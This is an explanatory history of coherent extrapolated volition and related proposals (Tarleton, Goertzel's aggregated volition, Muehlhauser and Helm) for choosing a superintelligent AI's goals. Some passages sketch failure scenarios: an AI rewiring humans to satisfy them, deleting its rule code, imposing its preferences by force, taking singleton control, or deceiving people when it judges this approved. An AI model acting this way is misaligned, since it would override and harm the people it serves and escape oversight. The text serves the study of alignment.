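# Early variants of coherent extrapolated volition, 2010 to 2012

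## The 2004 proposal and what it left open

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, put it forward in 2004 in an informal thirty-seven-page essay. He proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had matured further, and only where those improved wishes agree. Between 2010 and 2012 several writers restated or changed the idea, all working from that essay. Nick Tarleton wrote an account of CEV for the Singularity Institute in 2010. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, published a simpler variant, coherent aggregated volition, the same year, and he and Joel Pitt followed it with coherent blended volition in 2012.

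The Singularity Institute, a non-profit, later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three years before the essay, Yudkowsky (2001) had defined "Friendly AI" for the institute in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as AI that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He wrote at near-book length about how to design such a system but said less about what it should achieve. One of his stock summaries was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he conceded would make sense to other humans but not to a young AI.

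### The goal and the machinery that keeps to it

CEV addresses only one part of the Friendly AI problem, and Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, distinguished that part more clearly than Yudkowsky had. He divided the problem into three tasks: building an AI that pursues its goals rationally given what it knows, making the goals stable so that their spirit survives when the AI meets strange circumstances or rewrites its own code, and choosing goals that will benefit humans if the first two tasks succeed. CEV addresses the third task, which concerns goal-system content, meaning what the AI aims at, rather than the machinery.

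In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) treated the choice of a goal for an AI as enormously important, but thought the hard part was specifying any goal at all without accidentally killing everyone. An AI that learns to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and one that seeks presses of a reward button might fill it with ever larger records of its own reward. CEV is a proposal for a decent goal to give the AI once engineers have solved this problem.

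Yudkowsky ruled out giving the AI a written list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a list of ten principles would leave out nearly everything, and whoever wrote it might get those ten wrong and be unable to change them later. The AI would instead have to find out what people want by studying them.

### The definition, clause by clause

The essay uses "volition" in a special sense. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, since he would have asked for B had he known. Extrapolation is the step from the actual Fred to the better-informed one, and in this case the step is easy to overlook. If Fred were instead a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of artificial intelligence, he would need years of learning before he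 could say what code he would want a Friendly AI to run. Different possible Freds would also give different answers.

Yudkowsky defines CEV in eight clauses, in what he calls poetic terms. The first, that we "knew more", covers cases like the boxes. The second is that we "thought faster". His example is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week's thought. He also uses the phrase to cover thinking smarter. The third, that we "were more the people we wished we were", covers people's wishes about their own wishes, since everyone has traits they would change if they could. The fourth is that we "had grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so a forecast of each person maturing alone in a padded cell would be wrong, and it would also leave out the social pressures that make people kinder.

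Two more clauses limit when the AI may act. The first lets it act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", so if humanity's course depends on decisions that people have yet to make, the AI should leave the options open and wait. The second lets it act where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which concerns agreement between people. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%.

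The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the model of Fred's volition includes only the desires Fred would want included. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. For this reason Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic". It needs to be good enough to work out what procedure humanity would prefer. That procedure, which might not be an AI, may then replace it.

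In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he wanted the AI's own decision process to approximate what extrapolated humankind would decide, including decisions about the AI's code. On the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky and others discussed superhuman AI, Michael Roy Ames had described the collective volition as data for the AI to consult in serving humanity. Yudkowsky rejected this reading because an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human wishes could succeed by altering humans until their wishes were easy to satisfy.

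### Fred and Steve

The clause about "the people we wished we were" is the most morally important, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with a planned murder. Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he stops believing in celestial beings. The AI also finds, from the history of Fred's mind, that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred and that his talk of protecting others is rationalisation. When the AI models a Fred with less hatred, he rejects the plan and is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

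The procedure contains no rule against killing, so the only reasons against the murder here are Fred's own principle, hope and predictable regret. If Fred approved of his hatred on reflection, the clause would give no reason against the murder, and Steve's safety would depend on what everyone else wanted.

Yudkowsky did not think one person should override another's decision by extrapolating what they would want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky wrote, that settles it, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for somebody's own good. He exempted the machine from this rule because a genie that grants Fred a wish it knows to be fatal, just because Fred insisted, seemed to him hardly better than a murderer. That is a fair point about fatal wishes, but it is less clear that it applies to the rest of a person's life. Goertzel later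 raised this concern more forcefully by retelling the story with a marriage in place of the murder.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three quantities to track the several ways extrapolation can go wrong. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute, his volition about the banana is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the point seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky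 put Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance.

In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, wishes cohere when many extrapolated people strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. The AI may then use its power in proportion to that agreement, and a veto needs less agreement than a positive instruction. Yudkowsky thought that an 80% chance of our distant future selves prizing cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp, would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with it but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down.

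Two days after drafting these rules, Yudkowsky wrote that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world for humanity to live in. If the starting procedure demands broad agreement for every change, that demand is hard to escape later, even if nearly everyone would be better off without it. He therefore reclassified the rules about agreement as part of the pleasant world and allowed them into the starting procedure only if they did not obstruct it. The published text includes both the rules and the retraction, but no other rule for the starting procedure.

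### The open questions

Yudkowsky presented the essay as unfinished and said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. The essay leaves five questions open, some that he acknowledged and others that are apparent from the text.

1. Whose wishes count? Yudkowsky starts from the billions of humans now alive and leaves it to their extrapolated wishes to admit anyone else, such as chimpanzees. Infants and people with Alzheimer's disease trouble him, because an extrapolation of such a mind taken alone might not contain the wish for what others would call rescue. Much later, in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he defended the living as the simplest circle that takes in everyone in the present political process. A commenter there replied with rival schemes, among them weight by present influence and equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and thought none of them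 a natural point of agreement.

2. How does one extrapolate a mind? The essay's name for this step is "something complicated". Yudkowsky does describe the result he wants to approximate: insert new knowledge into a person, have her sit and think for a year, see what she believes after fifty years of growing up. He gives no method for predicting that. He also concedes that the order in which the procedure takes its steps may matter, and that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person. On that last problem he told readers to ask him again in a year.

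3. How much agreement is enough? There is no threshold. Yudkowsky insists that the AI must never force agreement, and that "humanity wants nothing in this sense" is a possible answer. He expects better, since many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact, and since hatreds point in opposite directions and cancel while love adds up. The second reason is an analogy (he compares love to the photons in a laser) and gives no evidence about how real populations would come out.

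4. How do wishes weigh against one another? Strong emotion and settled conviction add weight, but the essay contains no scale for comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's. Yudkowsky disliked giving the wise or the kind a larger say. He also faced the case where 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish at the core and votes to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called it "a real possibility" under CEV and declined to rule it out in advance, on the ground that programmers who fix the outcome have taken over the world.

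5. Can a machine compute the result? Yudkowsky thought that it might predict a population where it could not predict a person. It might be 99% sure, say, that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would accept some proposition. He granted that enough spread would kill the idea.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought failure likely on this fifth point. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) argued that any prediction yields a range of possible futures, and that a single collective volition may not hold across all of them. Yudkowsky had partly answered this objection by asking only for rough agreement on a few emergency measures. Hibbard also made a point that is harder to answer, that an AI that shuts itself down when it finds no agreement does nothing to stop somebody else from building one with worse goals.

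Yudkowsky was also undecided about whether anyone should review the predicted outcome before the AI acts. He considered a "Last Judge", a person who would see the outcome and give a single yes or no. But any good future will contain something that would horrify people today, as America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, so a Last Judge might veto a good result. He left the decision to Friendly AI theory, which was still unfinished.

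### Who was discussing it by 2010

The essay first appeared on the wiki of the SL4 list as "Collective Volition". Yudkowsky announced it through the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), joking that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole species approved. SL4 members such as Christian Rovner and Samantha Atkins supplied several of the questions he answers in the essay's closing pages. He considered debating what CEV would choose great fun but useless, and tried to keep the list from doing it by asking for a donation first. A donation of $10 bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass until the Singularity.

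No revised version followed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *What I think if not why* remarked that Yudkowsky had marked the essay slightly obsolete in 2004 and had reported no progress since.

By 2010 the discussion had moved to blogs and to LessWrong, a web forum where Yudkowsky also wrote. Goertzel published his variant on his blog that March, drawing on a list of desirable properties for a superintelligence by Roko Mijic, another participant in these debates. In the LessWrong thread *Criticisms of CEV request for links*, more than six years after the essay, readers pointed one another to Tarleton's paper and to objections by the forum members Wei Dai and Marcello. One reader found the words "coherent" and "extrapolated" frightening, and thought "coherent" meant that the AI would discard the wishes of people it judged irrational. Others answered that it meant only broad agreement,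 and explained extrapolation with the example of the two boxes. The objector still wanted to replace the two words with "collective" and "expressed", and to have people negotiate their differences themselves.

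## A procedure in place of a moral theory: the Singularity Institute's version for machine ethics

Tarleton aimed his 2010 paper at researchers in machine ethics, a small academic field that tries to make artificial agents behave ethically. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) trace the field to the work of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, most of which appeared after Yudkowsky's essay. These researchers already had several methods for giving a machine a morality, and CEV looked odd beside them because it contains no moral theory. Tarleton kept Yudkowsky's proposal and presented it as a solution to a problem the field already had.

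### Programming a theory or learning from cases

In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) justified the field first by arguing that machines already did things with ethical consequences and would soon do more. They mentioned a South Korean plan, backed by more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists, to put a robot in every home by 2010.

Machine ethics researchers wanted to build what they called an artificial moral agent. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) reported in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* that everyone in the field expected such an agent to do its job safely and responsibly. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone could, or should, build a "full" ethical agent, which would make explicit moral judgements and justify them as a person does.

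Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit described two routes to such a machine in 2008, top-down and bottom-up. On the top-down route, the builders program the machine to apply a moral theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or the Golden Rule. On the bottom-up route, the machine works out general principles from particular cases. The mathematician I. J. Good had imagined a machine of this kind in 1982. People would give it many examples of conduct that others called ethical, along with discussions of ethics, and it would form its own consistent theories from them.

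Suppose a man with dementia asks a care robot where his wife is, and she died ten years ago. A top-down robot might apply a rule against lying and tell him she is dead. A bottom-up robot would draw on hundreds of answers that nurses had approved, and might tell him she is out shopping.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), written for the same institute two years after Tarleton's paper, collects objections to giving a machine moral rules. The problems matter more as the machine becomes more powerful. Rules conflict with one another, and even a single rule can conflict with itself, as when a machine must never harm humans but every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody. If the programmers keep a rule separate from the machine's goals, a very capable machine will treat it as an obstacle and could delete that part of its code or build a new machine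 without it. If they write the rule into the goals, they need exact definitions of "harm" and "human", which nobody has.

Muehlhauser and Helm argued against learning from cases by repeating a story from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. In the story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest, using photographs without tanks from one day and photographs with tanks from a later day. The network did well, even on photographs from those two days that were not used in training, but then failed on a new set. The photographs without tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The story as they quote it has no names or dates, so it is weak evidence that this happened. But the mechanism is plausible enough, and a superintelligent machine would meet and create situations unlike any training case.

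Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system must be explicit to be safe, but they had just rejected explicit moral theories. The institute proposed specifying how the machine should find the values, without specifying the values themselves.

### Assumptions that suit a household robot

Tarleton, Carl Shulman and Henrik Jonsson laid some of the groundwork in 2009, when they were visiting fellows at the institute and wrote two short papers for a conference in Tokyo. One of them, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, is about the difference between the robots that machine ethics researchers had in mind and machines with human-level or greater intelligence.

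The argument starts from Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines. A situation-action machine follows rules for responding to particular stimuli. It has goals only in the sense that its designers had goals when they wrote the rules, and it behaves well as long as the world resembles the one they expected. A choice machine has a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected score.

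Shulman and colleagues identified four assumptions that let designers rely on such implicit goals:

- The machine cannot alter its own architecture. A more capable AI might rewrite its goals, so designers would need a goal system that the AI has no reason to change.
- Humans are stronger than the machine and can make cooperation worth its while. An advanced AI could impose its preferences by force, so it would have to prefer the outcomes humanity prefers for their own sake.
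- Engineers can test the machine in conditions close to those in which it will work. As an AI grows, its knowledge, abilities and incentives all change, and motives that produced harmless behaviour early on may later cause a catastrophe.
- Design proceeds in small steps with people watching. If AIs begin to design better AIs, progress may jump, and the resulting system would be free to act on whatever goals it then has.

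They took the last two assumptions from Wallach, Allen and Smit, so they were criticizing the field's leading authors as well as loose thinking in general. They added that software copies easily, so the first superintelligent program might soon become billions, many of them doing AI research.

They inferred from this that a very capable AI should be closer to a choice machine, with values that "fully reflect those of humanity". The three-page paper mostly supports its claims by citation. It gives good reasons to distrust implicit goals in a powerful machine, but does less to show that an explicit utility function would be safer, since a choice machine with slightly wrong values would pursue them in every new situation. The paper also concedes that people have little insight into the causes of their own moral intuitions, which makes those values hard to write down.

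### The free variables of consequentialism

In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argued that an instruction to program utilitarianism into a machine is incomplete, because the theory has many "free variables", settings that it leaves open and about which people's intuitions conflict. Utilitarianism still looks like the natural theory for a choice machine because it already ranks outcomes by how much welfare they contain. It is a form of consequentialism, the view that the results of an action make it right or wrong.

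LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a wiki summary of that paper, gives examples. A hedonistic utilitarian, who counts pleasure and pain, needs a scale that covers every experience, and hedonists disagree about how much each experience is worth. A preference utilitarian has to define a preference and decide whether people must actually get what they want or only need to feel satisfied. Every utilitarian has to compare welfare between people and either add it up or average it.

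Two machines that both maximise welfare can reach opposite verdicts if one adds up people's welfare and the other averages it. Suppose the choice is between a small future, in which one billion people each have a welfare of 10 on some agreed scale, and a crowded future, in which ten billion people each have a welfare of 2. The machine that adds will choose the crowded future, because its total is 20 billion rather than 10 billion. The machine that averages will choose the small future, because its average is 10 rather than 2.

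The disagreement between total and average utilitarianism rarely shows up among human utilitarians. When the number of people is fixed, the total is the average multiplied by a constant, so both methods rank every option in the same order. The choice between them would matter immediately for a machine that can influence how many people exist.

Shulman and colleagues anticipated the reply that consequentialists of different schools recommend roughly the same actions, so the details hardly matter. According to the LessWrong summary, they answered that human moral decisions come largely from unconscious intuitions, and that the stated principles are mostly rationalisation. Human consequentialists may therefore agree because they share intuitions, which a machine with only the stated principle would lack. For example, a machine that maximises the average welfare of the people now alive could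 raise it by painlessly killing everyone below the average. A human who holds the same principle would look for a reason not to. The argument would work even if stated principles were not mostly rationalisation, as long as people bring more to a moral decision than the principle they would state.

Other moral theories have difficulties too. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, a later paper on machines that follow moral duties, concludes that deontological morality is "no royal road to safe AI" and may bring risks of its own. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, whose subtitle promises to explain why an AI should not have a utility function, Eckersley argued that utility functions run into trouble when several objectives matter independently and none reduces to another. Ethicists have proved impossibility theorems about such cases.

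Shulman and colleagues drew a milder conclusion. They doubted that philosophers would agree on a theory by debate alone, and they were wary of bottom-up learning because a machine may generalise wrongly. They recommended that machine ethicists draw on moral psychology and neuroscience, but this research programme left open what a builder should put into the machine.

### Tarleton's argument

Tarleton filled the gap the next year with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. In the abstract, he observes that machine ethics applies to many kinds of agent but becomes especially difficult and important once an agent has at least human-level intelligence. He says that programming any specific normative theory into such an agent would face "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". He therefore proposes building a system that discovers what goals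 we would want such agents to have if we reflected. He credits this idea to Yudkowsky, compares it with other methods of building artificial moral agents, and describes which parts are still underspecified.

Tarleton co-wrote the two 2009 papers, so they suggest what the philosophical difficulties are. The free variables are a clear example. Tarleton's abstract does not list the "immediate ethical" difficulties, but Yudkowsky's essay suggests one, that programmers who write their own theory into a superintelligence impose it on everyone else.

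"Meta-level" here refers to the kind of question the programmers have to answer. On the top-down route, they must answer ordinary moral questions, such as whether a crowded future is better than one with fewer people, before they switch the machine on. Tarleton's route instead requires them to decide how a machine should find out what people would think about such questions if they had considered them properly.

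On this reading, CEV borrows from both of the older routes. As on the top-down route, somebody writes down an explicit specification, but it specifies a procedure. As on the bottom-up route, the values come from people. A robot trained bottom-up on nurses' answers learns what nurses approve of now, whereas a robot built on Tarleton's plan would try to work out what nurses, patients and everyone else would approve of if they knew, say, how such lies affect people with dementia over several years.

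Tarleton placed CEV among rival methods, gave a reason to prefer it, and presented its gaps as work for later researchers. The abstract does not change any of Yudkowsky's eight clauses.

### Roko Mijic's five properties

A list by Roko Mijic placed CEV differently, as one member of a class. Goertzel reported the list in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* as a set of properties that a superintelligence ought to have:

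- **Meta-algorithm.** The AI gathers most of its goals from human minds while it runs, and programmers do not write them in beforehand. This is the step that Tarleton argued for.
- **Factually correct beliefs.** The AI works out the true answer to factual questions and adjusts any preference that depends on a mistake, as with Fred and the two boxes.
- **Singleton.** People build only one superintelligence, and it takes control of the whole future, as far as anything from Earth could ever reach.
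- **Reflection.** Preferences undergo revision in the manner of John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements against each other until they fit.
- **Preference aggregation.** The AI combines the preferences of a whole group "somehow".

CEV has all five, but so could many other designs. One could replace Yudkowsky's rule about agreement with a weighted vote and keep everything else. Another could drop reflection, which would leave something like a worldwide opinion poll with the factual errors corrected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "indirect normativity" for designs in which an AI works out its standards by a procedure, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as an early version of it.

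The list also separates commitments that readers might otherwise accept or reject together. Yudkowsky's eight clauses do not specify how many superintelligences there should be, so a reader can like extrapolation and still dislike the singleton. Goertzel approved of reflection, aggregation and the meta-algorithm, but thought nobody could yet know whether a singleton was best. He wanted only a bias towards correct beliefs. He pointed out that a person may have built a life around a false belief, and that it is hard to predict how she would respond to losing it, particularly as her response depends on how the people around her respond. His own variant works with one superintelligence or many, and does not explicitly include reflection, although he approved of it.

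### Ideal preferences

Muehlhauser and Helm reached the same recommendation as Tarleton through a longer argument, and they linked CEV to an existing branch of moral philosophy. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles the reader supplies, everywhere and forever. The genie takes its instructions literally and can reach its goals by methods that nobody expects.

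They then test theories on the genie. Told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. Told to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. Telling it to satisfy people's desires is also risky, because those desires are inconsistent and one person's often conflict with another's. As Yudkowsky had feared, the genie could find it easier to rewire everyone, perhaps to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

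Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show with these thought experiments that every theory fails. They name more than a dozen theories that they did not examine, including contractarian and virtue theories, and invite readers to test them. They look for firmer support in psychology. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes they secretly gave him the other photograph instead. Very few men noticed. Those who missed the swap readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, citing, for example, the woman's smile when the woman they had chosen looked solemn. The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something. It gives weaker support to the claim that people do not know their own values, because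 it tested only quick choices between strangers' faces.

Their positive case begins with desires about desires. Mary wants to eat cake and wishes she did not want to. Ryan lost his sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he had it back. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a person's real wants may be those of a better-informed version of her, whose desires are closer to the ones she wishes she had and came about in ways she approves of. Philosophers such as Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis had developed theories of this kind, known as "ideal preference" or "full information" theories. Muehlhauser and Helm present CEV as one such theory, applied to humanity and proposed as the goal of a self-improving AI.

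Muehlhauser and Helm list six advantages of this procedure. Two follow from its definition: the machine aims at what people would want after reflection, and their moral views can keep developing after it starts. The other four depend on how reflection turns out. It may remove contradictions within a person, simplify her values, bring different people closer together, and so produce values tidy enough to put into a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm rightly hedge these predictions, since reflection only sometimes simplifies what a person cares about, and a wider education can also give her many new things to care about. Their example of convergence is a Christian and a Muslim who both learn that neither of their gods exists. They assume that this is true, and they don't address the difficulty Goertzel had raised about how believers would react.

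They also suggested a way to start working out a person's utility function, which is hard to infer from behaviour because people's choices are often inconsistent. Neuroscientists distinguish a "model-based" system in the brain, which deliberates about consequences, from a habitual "model-free" system, which repeats whatever worked before. If the inconsistency comes mainly from the model-free system, researchers might be able to read a person's real utility function from the model-based one. Researchers could test parts of this proposal, but calling that utility function "real" is a moral judgement. Someone who is kind out of habit but selfish when she stops to calculate would be classified as selfish.

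### Whether the choice disappears or moves

Muehlhauser and Helm ended with open questions, starting with which extrapolation algorithm to use and why. This looks a lot like the question of which moral theory to use. They also never tested their own favoured theory on the genie. A literal genie told to do what people would want if they knew more would need to know which facts to supply, in what order, and how much a person may change before she counts as somebody else. Muehlhauser and Helm thought Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" was especially vulnerable.

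A programmer taking the top-down route must choose between total and average welfare. With a procedure, the machine instead predicts which one people would favour after reflection, which is a question of fact, though a very hard one. But the programmers must still choose a rule for combining people's views. Suppose that 60% would favour total welfare and 40% average welfare. Under a majority rule, the machine would maximise the total and build a more crowded future. Under Yudkowsky's rule, it would find no agreement and leave the matter open.

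Goertzel suspected that CEV would have many adjustable settings if anybody wrote it out precisely. If Fred has inconsistent wishes, there are many people he might become, and a procedure that averages over them must specify how to weight each one. A small change in one weight could change the procedure's conclusion about what Fred "really" wants.

Yudkowsky answered that people's extrapolated wishes may replace a badly chosen procedure. But the first run still needs a rule, and he noticed himself that a first rule can be hard to escape. If 60% of extrapolated people want decisions by majority and 40% want them by unanimous consent, the rule they end up with depends on which one the programmers chose first. If the machine starts with majority rule, the majority keeps it. If it starts with unanimity, that rule stays because changing it needs everyone's consent and the 40% refuse.

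One response is to add another level and let a further procedure choose the procedure. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, focuses on the temptation to add "a new layer of indirection" each time the hard question comes back. One researcher there agreed that his own work tended to avoid the question in this way, and described it, half joking, as adding infinitely many layers.

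Another response is to fix some values outright. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because its only test of a right answer is what humanity would want. If an AI concluded that idealised humanity approves of some kindly deception, it would deceive. The paper instead proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish can override. People can check some of these requirements today, but whoever writes them is again writing values into the machine, even if the list is short.

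I think replacing a moral theory with a procedure helps, even though it still requires a choice of values. A person who writes down a theory must get every free variable right at once, and will probably miss some. A procedure lets the machine draw on the intuitions that Shulman and colleagues said a programmed theory leaves out. People who disagree about ethics might also be able to agree on a procedure.

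The value of this approach depends on whether different reasonable procedures would reach similar results. If they would, the programmers' choice among them matters little. Muehlhauser and Helm listed convergence as an open question, and some later writers expect very little of it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to CEV on the grounds that people have only the detailed moralities of their own cultures, with no shared human core. If that is right, two sensible procedures could produce very different futures, and the programmers who picked one would be choosing humanity's values without knowing what they had chosen. A written moral theory at least lets other people work out some of the consequences and object before anyone switches the machine on.

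## Coherent aggregated volition: a consistent summary of what people already want

In March 2010 Goertzel proposed coherent aggregated volition (CAV) because he doubted that CEV would be workable any time soon and wanted a procedure that researchers could try out on a small scale before anyone relied on it. Like CEV, CAV takes its goals from human minds, but it does not predict how those minds would develop. The machine would collect people's current goals and beliefs and search for a single set that is close to them, short, free of contradictions and in line with the evidence. Goertzel admitted that this was "rather boring" compared with CEV.

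He also went back to the ordinary meaning of "volition". In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the word means roughly what a person chooses, so Fred's volition in Yudkowsky's story includes killing Steve. CAV has no step to examine and remove Fred's hatred. Any protection for Steve has to come from other people's goals and the way the machine combines them.

### Goals and beliefs in one set

Goertzel used the word "gobs" (plural "gobses") for a set of goals and beliefs. He grouped them because the meaning of a goal usually depends on beliefs. For example, two parents may both want their children to be healthy, while one believes that vaccines prevent disease and the other believes that they cause it. A machine that recorded only the goal would record the parents as agreeing, even though one would vaccinate and the other would not.

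A gobs can contain contradictions, and a person can hold several gobses to different degrees. Someone might be a pacifist most of the time but want revenge after reading the news. The machine would record both outlooks and give the pacifist one more weight.

The machine also needs to measure how far apart two gobses are, using what Goertzel called a "gobs metric". A simple one is the Hamming distance, which counts the questions that two people answer differently. Computer scientists had already used it to merge conflicting sources of information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains, and some thought the same methods could merge goals. Goertzel did not mention this work, although CAV closely resembles it.

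People may disagree about the metric too, but Goertzel expected them to disagree less about metrics than about gobses. A Catholic and an atheist disagree about God, but both would probably say that Catholicism is closer to Lutheranism than to Buddhism. He gave no evidence for this expectation, and there are exceptions. A Stalinist and a Trotskyist may each insist that their views are far apart, even though an outsider can hardly tell them apart.

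### The four criteria

The machine looks for the gobs that does best on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that it has a short description.
- It is similar, on average, to the gobses in the population.
- Its beliefs have a lot of evidence behind them.

In the name, "coherent" refers to consistency and compactness, and "aggregated volition" refers to average similarity. Without the compactness requirement, the machine could return an enormous list of what each person wants in each situation. The list might be consistent and close to everybody's views, but it would not help the machine in a situation that nobody had thought about. A short description has to consist of general rules, which the machine can apply to new situations.

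Goertzel used the evidence criterion to give CAV a mild bias towards true beliefs, which he preferred to Mijic's stricter requirement. Suppose most people in a population believe that a herbal tea cures malaria, and want hospitals to give it to patients. CEV would correct the belief and then work out what people want. Under CAV, the belief's popularity counts in its favour and the evidence counts against it, so the result depends on the weight given to each. Goertzel did not specify whether the AI would itself believe the tea works or would only use the belief to interpret what people want, which could make a large difference to how patients are treated.

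No gobs is likely to come first on all four criteria, so the machine needs a way to trade them off. Goertzel called the search "multi-extremal optimization", apparently meaning that it optimises several things at once. He mentioned two ways to define the best result. One is the highest weighted sum of the scores. The other is a Pareto optimum, a gobs that no alternative beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. There are usually many Pareto optima, so somebody would still have to choose among them.

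A search like this always returns a result, however divided people are. CAV would therefore produce goals even where CEV would find no agreement and not act, unless CAV's builders added a minimum score, which Goertzel did not propose.

### A fishing ban

Goertzel gave no worked examples, so the two here are illustrations and not his own. Ann, Bill and Carla live in a town that has to decide whether to ban fishing in its lake. They consider three statements:

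- a: Fish feel pain.
- b: The town has the right to restrict fishing.
- c: The town should ban fishing.

Ann, Bill and Carla all accept that c holds exactly when a and b both hold. Ann accepts a, b and c, Bill accepts only a, and Carla accepts only b. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, their views on (a,b,c) are (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0).

Two of the three people accept a, two accept b, and only Ann accepts c. The majority view is therefore (1,1,0), meaning that fish feel pain and the town has the right to act, but it should not ban fishing. This contradicts the rule everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with the same pattern of votes, in which three judges decide whether somebody broke a contract. Legal scholars call the problem the doctrinal paradox.

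The table gives the Hamming distance from each candidate view to each person's view.

| Candidate | To Ann | To Bill | To Carla | Mean distance | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0), the majority view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| (1,1,1), Ann's view | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 | Yes |
| (1,0,0), Bill's view | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4/3 | Yes |
| (0,1,0), Carla's view | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | Yes |
| (0,0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 | Yes |

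The contradictory view is the closest to the three people. Suppose the machine scores each candidate by its mean distance plus a penalty for inconsistency, and the lowest score wins. If the penalty is less than 1/3, the contradictory view wins. With a penalty of 0.2, for example, it scores 1.2, while the best consistent views score about 1.33. The machine's goals would then contain a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reasoned that way could justify any action.

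Researchers on judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine their answers to connected questions, can avoid this by considering only consistent candidates. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) analyses a procedure that picks the consistent set of answers with the smallest total disagreement with the members' answers. Its result matches the majority's answers whenever those are consistent, but it needs a separate rule to break ties. Goertzel could also have required consistency, but he listed it as one of four criteria.

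Even with that requirement, the views of Ann, Bill and Carla tie at 4/3, and evidence may not break the tie. Good evidence that fish feel pain would count against Carla's view. But the views of Ann, who wants a ban, and Bill, who does not, would still be tied, because they disagree about the town's rights, which biology cannot settle.

The choice would then rest on compactness, which depends on how the machine writes its descriptions. If the machine lists only the statements it accepts, Bill's view is shorter, with one item to Ann's three. If the machine has a short code for "accept everything", Ann's view may be shorter, so the coding convention could determine whether the town bans fishing.

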